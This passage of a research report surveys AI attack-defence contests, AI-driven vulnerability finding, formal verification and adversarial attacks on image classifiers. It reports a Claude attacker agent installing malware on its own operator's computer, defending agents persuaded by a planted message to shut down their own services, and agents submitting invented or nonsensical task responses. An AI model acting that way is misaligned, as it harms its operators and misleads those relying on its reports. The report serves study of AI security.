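| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Mayhem came sixth of seven in both attack and defence but won because it kept its software running. It won even though it broke down for most of the last 30 rounds.

The highest score was less than 11% above the lowest under the contest's formula, but all seven programs still had a lot of room for improvement. When Mayhem then entered the contest for human hackers at the DEF CON conference, it finished last of 15.

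### Claude against Claude

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between AI teams on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking practice. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, and every agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams received identical Linux machines. The defending agent had the administrator's password for its own team's machine, while the attacking agent had only the address of the opponent's. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team could earn up to 300 points for flags and 200 for uptime.

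| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept full uptime | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks about twice as successful as attack if any successful patch counts, and chance alone would produce so large a gap only about 2% of the time. Attackers are slightly more successful if the patch must also leave the service fully available, and they lead by 13 percentage points if the defender must keep intruders out as well.

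Neither of those last two gaps is statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues take this as a sign of near-parity, but the sample is too small to establish that. Under the strictest definition of defence, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

The defence rate also can't be worked out from the attack rate, because a defender can patch one flaw and leave another open, and a machine can stay safe because the attacker is weak. In the published match results, nobody broke into 33 of the 46 machines, and the defender had patched nothing on 16 of those 33.

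Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws. In eight of these, neither attacker got in, and in four of those eight, neither defender found a flaw either. These four draws differ from a chess draw between strong engines, where each side answers the other's threats, because neither side made a threat or prevented one.

Uptime decided nearly every match that had a winner. Three of the eleven winners captured flags, but in two of those matches the loser had captured a flag of the same value, so only one team won through a better attack. In another match, a team found and patched a flaw, had some downtime, and lost 171–200 to a team that had found nothing.

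Teams that patched something kept full uptime 44% of the time, compared with 67% for teams that patched nothing. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points for the disruption. This may explain the difference, though it could also be chance.

The agents weren't fully autonomous, because people sometimes had to redirect them. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, the software that ran both teams' agents. Their affiliation gave neither side an advantage, but it is a reason to be wary of the paper's advice that defenders adopt open-source tools such as CAI.

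### Ties in 20-minute matches

Alias Robotics also developed CAIBench, which includes matches between different models. The company's own model, alias1, played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines, with 20 minutes for each.

| Opponent | alias1 won | Tied | alias1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that the ties reflect comparable abilities in attack and defence. That may well be true, but both abilities seem to be poor. The researchers' timelines show little success in attack and services that frequently broke or went offline.

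If the ties came from unfinished attacks, they should be rarer on machines that are quick to break into. All four matches on the two machines rated "very easy" had a winner, while nine of the 16 matches on the other eight machines were ties. If ties were distributed at random, all nine would fall on the harder machines about 7% of the time, so this is only weak support for that explanation. Both matches on the hardest machine also had a winner, perhaps because a team can win on uptime even if no attack succeeds.

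The earlier matches between copies of Claude support the same conclusion. In seven of the 13 break-ins, the attacker never captured a flag. Balassone and colleagues calculate that if each of those break-ins had led to a user flag, 15 of the 23 matches, rather than 11, would have had a winner.

More thinking time makes draws more common in chess, but it would probably make them rarer in these contests, at least at first, because breaking into a well-protected network takes far longer than 20 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model, needed a median of 15 hours in the Zero Energy test. But longer matches would also give defenders more time, and neither study varied the match length.

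Alias Robotics built the alias1 model, the agent software and all ten machines used in the CAIBench matches, so they aren't a neutral comparison of models. The company reports that in a separate set of matches against rival coding agents, alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best. That figure compares alias1's best scores from four matches with each rival's scores from one.

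Changing how the agents work together can also change the result. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave an attacker and a defender on the same team a shared map of possible attack routes, with a game-theoretic analysis of which routes mattered most. On one of the very easy machines, this team won 52.4% of matches against a team without the map, which won 28.6%. On the other, it won 55% against a team whose two agents had separate maps, which won 15%. The percentages fit about 20 matches on each machine, too few to be confident of the size of the effect. If the effect is real, the agents in the earlier matches performed well below what their models could do.

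### The AI Cyber Challenge of 2025

DARPA's next large contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested how well AI systems find and repair flaws. In the final, seven systems analysed real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted most of the flaws. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, the systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, each with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

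Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, entrants found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The rise is encouraging, but the two rounds used different programs and rules. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in the final because they include only the scored projects.

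Carney gives the average cost as about $152 per successful task. A task could be a patch, but it could also be an input that crashed the program, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a report that linked several findings, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, though part of that money went on duplicated work and on the other tasks.

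DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta's system as the winner. Scores varied widely, from 393 points for the winner to 219 for the runner-up and 10 for the last-placed team.

No opponent attacked the repaired programs, so the contest measured only repair. The organisers tested each patch against crash-causing inputs from all seven teams, which is stricter than using only the team's own. But the teams had made those inputs to crash the original program, and rivals never got to study a patch and look for a way around it. This matters because new attacks can defeat a repair that stops the known ones. Repairs to the Go program KataGo stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat it.

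### Claude in the collegiate competition

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is closer to defending a real organisation. Each team of students has to run a network and complete business tasks while experienced hackers attack it. Anthropic has entered teams of Claude agents since 2025.

| Event | Date | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier | February 2025 | 10th of 28 |
| Western Regional | March 2025 | 6th of 9 |
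| Western Regional | March 2026 | 5th of 9 |
| National final | April 2026 | 7th of 11 |

Anthropic published the 2025 results and says the attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams in the qualifier. The 2026 regional result comes from *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* by Qweary (2026), one of the attackers. Claude's team that year consisted of 30 to 40 agents. It did worse than most of the student teams at keeping services running, but Qweary believes it submitted more responses to the business tasks than all the other teams combined. The judges found over half of its responses nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

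Fifth place therefore probably overstates how well Claude resisted attack. Its team also didn't have to protect the cameras, printers and industrial control panel that the students defended, because those devices needed physical connections.

Some of the attackers used Claude agents too, but one of their most effective moves was a message to the defending Claude agents. The defending agents had printed a letter boasting that they had found the server from which the attackers controlled their operation. The attackers replied that the address was wrong and that the agents should look more closely at their own services and files. Another attacker then took down the defenders' router. Once it was working again, the defending agents started to restore their services but soon began shutting them down, apparently because the message had convinced them that the attackers had tampered with the services.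 An attacker on a network may be able to talk to the defender, unlike a chess player, who can only make moves on the board, so a defence needs to withstand persuasion as well as software exploits.

At the national final, a team of up to 32 Claude agents finished ahead of four of the ten student teams, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) confirms that the university won. Two security professionals attacked Claude's team, relying heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The contest was close to Claude against Claude, except that the professionals chose the targets and watched for mistakes.

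Their agents could work alone for a while. While one of the two was at lunch, an agent noticed that a defending team had installed new software, looked up the software's default password and broke in. Another attacker's agent installed malware on its own operator's computer to see what the malware would do.

In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), the attacker explains that each team at the final had its own group of two to four attackers. A team's place therefore depended partly on who attacked it, so seventh of 11 at the final is hard to compare with fifth of nine at the regional, where every attacker could target every team.

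The DEF CON final, also an attack-defence contest, attracts some of the best human hackers. Claude solved none of the challenges in the 2025 qualifying round and did not reach the final. Carnegie Mellon University reports that a human team, MMM, won it.

### Whether the results show a trend

The Western Regional is the only one of these events with results for a Claude team in two successive years. The team moved from sixth to fifth, which is too small a change to show progress. It isn't evidence of a ceiling either, because a team's place depends on how everyone else performs. In 2026, each student team had $100 of Claude credit from Anthropic, and the attackers had their own AI agents.

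Claude's uptime results seem to have got worse. Anthropic wrote that in 2025 Claude's services held up against attacks that did more damage to the human teams, but in 2026 Claude had lower uptime than most human teams. Even if Claude had become a better defender, its results could have worsened because the attackers improved or the network changed. The 2026 network had nearly twice as many scored services as that season's earlier practice events.

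Repeating the CAIBench matches with newer models on both sides would be a better test. Researchers could run matches lasting 20 minutes, two hours and a day. If ties became more common with stronger models and longer matches, and the defenders were finding and fixing the flaws, these contests would look more like chess. If attackers won more often, the earlier ties would look like unfinished attacks. Matches between the new defenders and the 2025 attackers would show whether defence had improved.

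## Software flaws: whether the supply runs out

A program that never changes has a finite number of security flaws, so defenders who found and repaired them all would leave attackers nothing to exploit. In 2026, AI models reported possible flaws in open-source software far faster than people could check and repair them. The public figures don't show any heavily searched program running out of flaws.

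### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with preventing an attack, at given levels of investment. The paper compares defence to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth much more than twice as much.

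Their software example counts zero days, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends *A* units and the defender *D*, and neither spends more than *N*, the attacker can expect to hold

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero days, where (*N* − *D*)/*N* is the share of flaws the defender has missed. If both sides spend the same amount, this number rises from zero to *N*/4, when each has found half the flaws, and then falls back to zero. With little effort on either side, the two mostly find different flaws. With a lot of effort, the defender finds nearly everything.

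The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if discoveries overlap or returns diminish. They also think defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools could find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

Some contests may never reach the phase that favours defenders. When missiles attack a ship, each interceptor has some chance of missing, so doubling both arsenals doubles the expected number of hits. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that once a field approaches its performance ceiling, defenders may no longer have a better model than attackers,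 so safety depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence.

### A program with 100 flaws

An attacker may need only one good flaw, so the chance of having at least one matters more than the average number. As a simple illustration with invented numbers, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker alone knows a particular flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day is

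1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker is as likely to have a zero day when both sides find 99% of the flaws as when both find 1%. Defenders are safe only when they have found almost every flaw, and the share they can safely miss shrinks as programs grow. If a program had 10,000 flaws and each side had a 99.9% chance of finding each one, the attacker would still have about ten zero days.

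The last few flaws may also take a lot of effort to find. If each unit of effort finds the same share of the flaws that remain, going from 99% of flaws found to 99.9% takes as much effort as finding the first 90%.

Defenders do better if an attack requires several flaws, as when a browser's sandbox contains the damage from the first flaw. At 99%, the attacker has a 26% chance of holding at least two zero days, compared with 63% for at least one. A better model also helps the defender, but even a large lead may not be enough. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker only 10%, the attacker still has a 63% chance of holding at least one zero day.

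### When both sides find the same flaws

If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws. If they find exactly the same ones, the attacker never has a zero day. When each side finds a given flaw with probability *p* and their discoveries have correlation *r*, the chance that only the attacker knows the flaw falls to *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If both sides find 99% of the flaws, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the chance of at least one zero day from 63% to 9%. If both find half, the chance at that correlation is still 92%.

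Older evidence suggested that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that defenders' searches therefore barely reduce the attackers' supply. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports estimates from a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which the two sides' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. If mature software had nearly run out of flaws, both sides should have kept finding the same few. The low figure suggests that the easy flaws were gone but many hard ones remained.

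The overlap now seems to be growing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers find the same flaw more often as models improve. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November, although elsewhere the post gives 1,654. VulnCheck, a security company, infers that other people found and fixed many of the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the jump may partly reflect when it recorded the duplicates.

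Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders can find helps defenders only if they repair flaws quickly. If a defender's model finds a flaw and nobody fixes it, an attacker with a similar model will probably find it too.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes the results.

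Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports, before anyone checks it. Outside security firms then review some of them. The first three counts below and the ledger's count of repairs come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The higher count of repairs comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published at the end of November.

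| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that they judged valid | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repairs, according to the ledger | 217 |
| Repairs, according to the later article | 629 |

It makes sense to compare repairs with the 5,087 flaws that maintainers know about, which gives 4% by the lower count of repairs and 12% by the higher one. VulnCheck instead compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure", which is unfair because nobody has reviewed most of the candidates. The 4% and 12% figures also leave out some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without the repairs appearing in the ledger.

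The number of valid flaws also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic includes flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, such as some in rarely reachable code. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of valid flaws grew by 1,433 while the number of reviewed candidates grew by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed how it counts.

Human labor is the bottleneck in checking candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidates in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up, which moves some of the checking to them.

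Anthropic's figures don't include how long repairs take to reach users, but its deadlines give some idea of the delays. It currently aims to publish flaws within 90 days of reporting them, but by mid-November some serious flaws had passed that deadline and were still not public. From January 2027 the deadline will normally be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch becomes available before releasing the full technical details, though some users still won't have installed the patch by then. Anthropic accepts that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, will take longer to fix.

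### Slow repairs and new code

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts only flaws that the defender hasn't found, so a flaw drops out as soon as the defender knows about it, even if nobody has repaired it. To include delays in the 100-flaw illustration, suppose the defender repairs a known flaw in time with probability *q*. The attacker can then use any given flaw with probability

*p*(1 − *pq*).

If both sides find 99.9% of the flaws and the defender repairs 99% of those it knows about in time, the attacker has a 67% chance of finding a usable flaw, compared with 10% if repairs are instant. If the defender repairs only 90% in time, the attacker is almost certain to find one. As both sides get better at searching, the outcome depends more on how many known flaws the defender repairs in time.

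AI can speed up part of this work, and the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched most of the planted flaws they found. But maintainers still have to accept a patch and release it, and users have to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defence, because attackers gain if only they invest.

New code also keeps the supply of flaws from running out. Suppose developers repair every flaw in a program but add ten new ones each month, and attacker and defender each independently find 99% of them. The attacker has about a 10% chance of finding a zero day, a flaw the defender missed, among the new flaws in any month, and about a 70% chance of finding at least one over a year. Defenders can lower these odds by searching new code before they release it, when attackers usually can't see it.

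They can also remove code that attackers could reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an Anthropic project that covered 25 open-source programs. The researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". Removing code helps even if nobody knows which flaws it contained.

### Signs of a program running dry

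The clearest sign that the supply of flaws is running out would be repeated searches of the same program, with equal or better tools, finding fewer each time. Anthropic's published totals combine hundreds of programs and are still rising. The number of candidate flaws grew from 23,019 in May to 26,153 in early September and 37,966 in November.

The number of reported flaws per project hasn't fallen either. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes a total of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects on 22 May, or 5.7 per project. By November the average was 7.5. But Anthropic kept adding projects and working through its backlog, so the average could easily rise even if some projects were running out of flaws.

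The closest thing to evidence that flaws are running out comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They confirmed six flaws, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19 reports. The scanner may have found nothing serious because few serious flaws remain, but with so many rejections, its reports could also be unreliable. A second round with a stronger model would be more informative.

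A program can also appear free of flaws because one method has stopped finding them. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. When Anthropic had Claude examine 123 of these libraries in a different way, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

### Machine-checked proofs

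Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, in a form a computer can check. It used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*).

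These proofs are the best evidence for a true ceiling that favours defenders. A search can miss a flaw, but a correct proof rules out every flaw of a given kind, including those no attacker has thought of yet. In the 100-flaw illustration, a proof would reduce the number of such flaws to zero, so the attacker's skill would no longer matter.

Claude began with fuzz tests, small programs that pass inputs to a library. It proved that each compiled test program would finish normally on every permitted input, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code). In some cases it had to fix bugs first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits on inputs and the computing environment.

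| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | whatever the 239 test entry points can reach | functions that no test calls |
| Inputs | any input under 64 MB | larger inputs |
| Execution | one thread at a time | errors from several threads running at once |
| Machine | a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux | other chips, and any difference between the model and a real machine |
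| Failures | crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | most mistakes in logic, such as letting the wrong user in |

Within these limits, the guarantee is far stronger than any test could give. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Memory errors are serious because attackers often use them to run their own code. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

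But a proof about a library doesn't make the programs that use it secure. They may call it in ways the tests don't, or run on a different kind of chip. Developers would also need a new proof whenever they changed the code. And many attacks don't use memory errors. In AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a way to reach protected services.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

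Cryptographic defences had seemed secure because widely used algorithms had survived years of attempts to break them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic (Anthropic, 2026). Both found them while testing models they had not yet released. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and had always been there.

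The companies say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They haven't named the affected algorithms or published their methods. A weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave the attack far from practical, so outsiders can't judge from the statement how serious the findings are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

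Even a modest weakness shows that a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that attacks have reached their limit. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, but those failures also reflect the limits of the people and tools involved. Formal verification can prove that a program carries out an algorithm correctly, but for most encryption in everyday use, nobody has proved that the algorithm itself is hard to break. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics without the newly found weaknesses, but trust in them also rests partly on failed attacks.

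Repairs will be slower than for an ordinary software flaw, because everyone who uses a weak algorithm has to switch to another. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large technology companies also signed, supports the US government's call to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

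Defenders have a head start because both companies told the US government before they told the public. It is unclear how long this lead will last. The statement doesn't specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, but two separate discoveries in recent months suggest that others could find such weaknesses too. If the new standards remain secure, defenders will regain the advantage for data they encrypt after switching to them. Attackers could still try to decrypt older traffic they have already recorded.

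## Image classifiers: the long contest between attacks and defences

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build image classifiers that an attacker can't fool with tiny changes to a picture. On one of the most studied tests, the best published classifier still gets about a quarter of the altered pictures wrong, and nobody had beaten its score by April 2026, two years after it appeared. That score is well below the limit that one large study predicts, so the plateau is probably due more to high costs and waning interest than to a true ceiling.

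### The contest as a formula

The test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs that a classifier has to sort into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. Under the usual rules, the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the scale.

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *δ* the attacker's alteration. The classifier *f* depends on its weights *θ*, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss *L* is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and large when it doesn't. The defender wants the weights that achieve

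min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ],

where E means the average over all images. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the most damaging alteration for each image. Outside them, the defender picks the weights that keep the average damage as low as possible. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

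The formula gives the attacker the second move, which is a real advantage. Imagine two classifiers, A and B, and two alterations, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. If the defender has to choose first, the attacker picks the matching alteration and always wins. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender always wins. If both choose at random and in secret, each wins half the time. More generally,

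min over *θ* of max over *δ* of *L* ≥ max over *δ* of min over *θ* of *L*,

so going first never helps the defender. Von Neumann's theorem removes this gap by letting both players randomise in secret. But a finished classifier is a fixed file that an attacker can study for as long as they like, just as the Go adversary could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence, adversarial training, solves the formula approximately by playing both sides. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical version. Each round has five steps:

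1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random alteration to each.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every image has had ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, while keeping the classifier accurate on the originals.

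Ten moves of 2 are enough to take a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The gradient matters because there are too many possible alterations to search blindly. Even if values can change only in whole steps, an image with 3,072 colour values allows up to 17^3,072 alterations, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

The method takes about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training. It also makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust models label between 82% and 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers get close to 100%. The gap is still substantial between networks of the same design.

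The attack in steps 2 to 4 finds a bad alteration but not necessarily the worst one. If the attack is too weak, the classifier learns to resist only weak attacks.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Most other defences have fared badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier, but none came with a mathematical proof.

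Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient unusable. Some processed the image in a way that has no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The classifier was still easy to fool, but the standard attacks could no longer find the images that fooled it. Athalye and colleagues replaced the unusable gradient with an approximation and broke six defences completely and the seventh partly. Under these attacks, the six classified between 0% and 9% of test images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly.

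The remaining two defences used adversarial training. The better-known one, by Madry and colleagues, still labelled 47% of altered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its claims.

They also list warning signs that a defence has only disrupted the attack, without making the classifier harder to fool. An attacker with no limit on alterations can replace the whole picture, so an attack that still fails is faulty. An attacker who can see the network's weights should never do worse than one who can't. These checks matter for any claim of saturation, because an attack's success rate can level off when the attack is faulty.

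The obvious remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues got round all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. Almost all of these had passed adaptive tests by their inventors, yet the new attacks reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended classifier. The attacks were simpler than those the inventors had tried and used only well-known tools. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had also combined their defence with adversarial training, and the result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

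Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so breaking all thirteen doesn't establish a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose the defences before they knew the results, and they reported every result. Nicholas Carlini took part in both studies and in much of the later research, so the evidence comes from a small circle of attackers. This is less of a concern because both teams published their code, and the inventors of twelve of the thirteen defences agreed that the attacks worked.

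### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. A classifier gets credit for an image only if all four fail. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that robustness had been overestimated, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

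The RobustBench leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack under the same rules. Previously, researchers could choose which attack to test their own defence against and report the resulting accuracy. Now anyone can compare a new defence with dozens of others and quickly see if it only withstands weak attacks. Several published defences have robust accuracies below 2% on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list, which makes them no better in practice than an undefended classifier.

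Designers can adapt their defences to a fixed set of attacks, even without meaning to, so *RobustBench* invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard therefore shows both each model's AutoAttack score and its lowest score under any attack. For four of the 98 defended models, the two scores differ by more than one percentage point.

| Defence | AutoAttack score | Lowest known score |
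|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the 2024 record holder | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% |

Four in 98 is reassuring, but many of the other 94 may never have faced a serious adaptive attack. Two of the four would also have held records if judged by their AutoAttack scores. Stable Neural ODE would have led the field by almost five points in 2021, and MeanSparse would hold the record today. One would expect to find overestimates at the top of a leaderboard, since a lucky or misleading score is one way to get there.

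### The record on CIFAR-10

This is the best score on the leaderboard at the end of each year, using the lowest known score for each model.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | – |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 0 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.6 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 73.71% | 0 |

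The 2018 figure is for the adversarially trained classifier that Athalye and colleagues failed to break. Every record since has also come from some form of adversarial training.

The curve rose by only 0.7 points in the two years to the end of 2022 and looked saturated, but it rose by more than seven points in the next two years. Much of that rise came from artificial training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, but the 2023 record holder also trained on 50 million from an image generator, and the 2024 record holder used 300 million.

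The current record-holding classifier correctly labels 93.68% of the 10,000 test images when they are unaltered. It mislabels the other 632, and the attack makes it mislabel another 1,997.

A score of 73.71% is also less protection than it sounds, because it is an average over images, and a real attacker may be free to choose the image. If an attacker can try five randomly chosen pictures and needs only one mistake, the chance of success is

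1 − 0.7371⁵ ≈ 78%.

Even a classifier with 90% robust accuracy would fail 41% of the time.

### A predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the current record holder, also tried to work out how far the method can go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted curves to the results. With perfect artificial images, their main formula for the loss is

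*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only *E* remains. They convert this floor into a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record holder used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates the curve to nearly a billion times more computation.

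The fitted curves were useful at ordinary scales, where they indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, with the same amount of computing, and scored about one point higher. Some of the earlier slowdown had therefore come from using computing power inefficiently.

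The ceiling is much less certain, because it depends on the shape of the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three kinds of curve, which agree well enough over the range of the experiments but imply different limits. Two include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and for one of their real datasets that floor is 0.55 or 0.56. The third is a power law without a floor, and for the same dataset it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below both floors.

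### Pictures that people also get wrong

To find out why there might be a limit, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best classifier. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their overall score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

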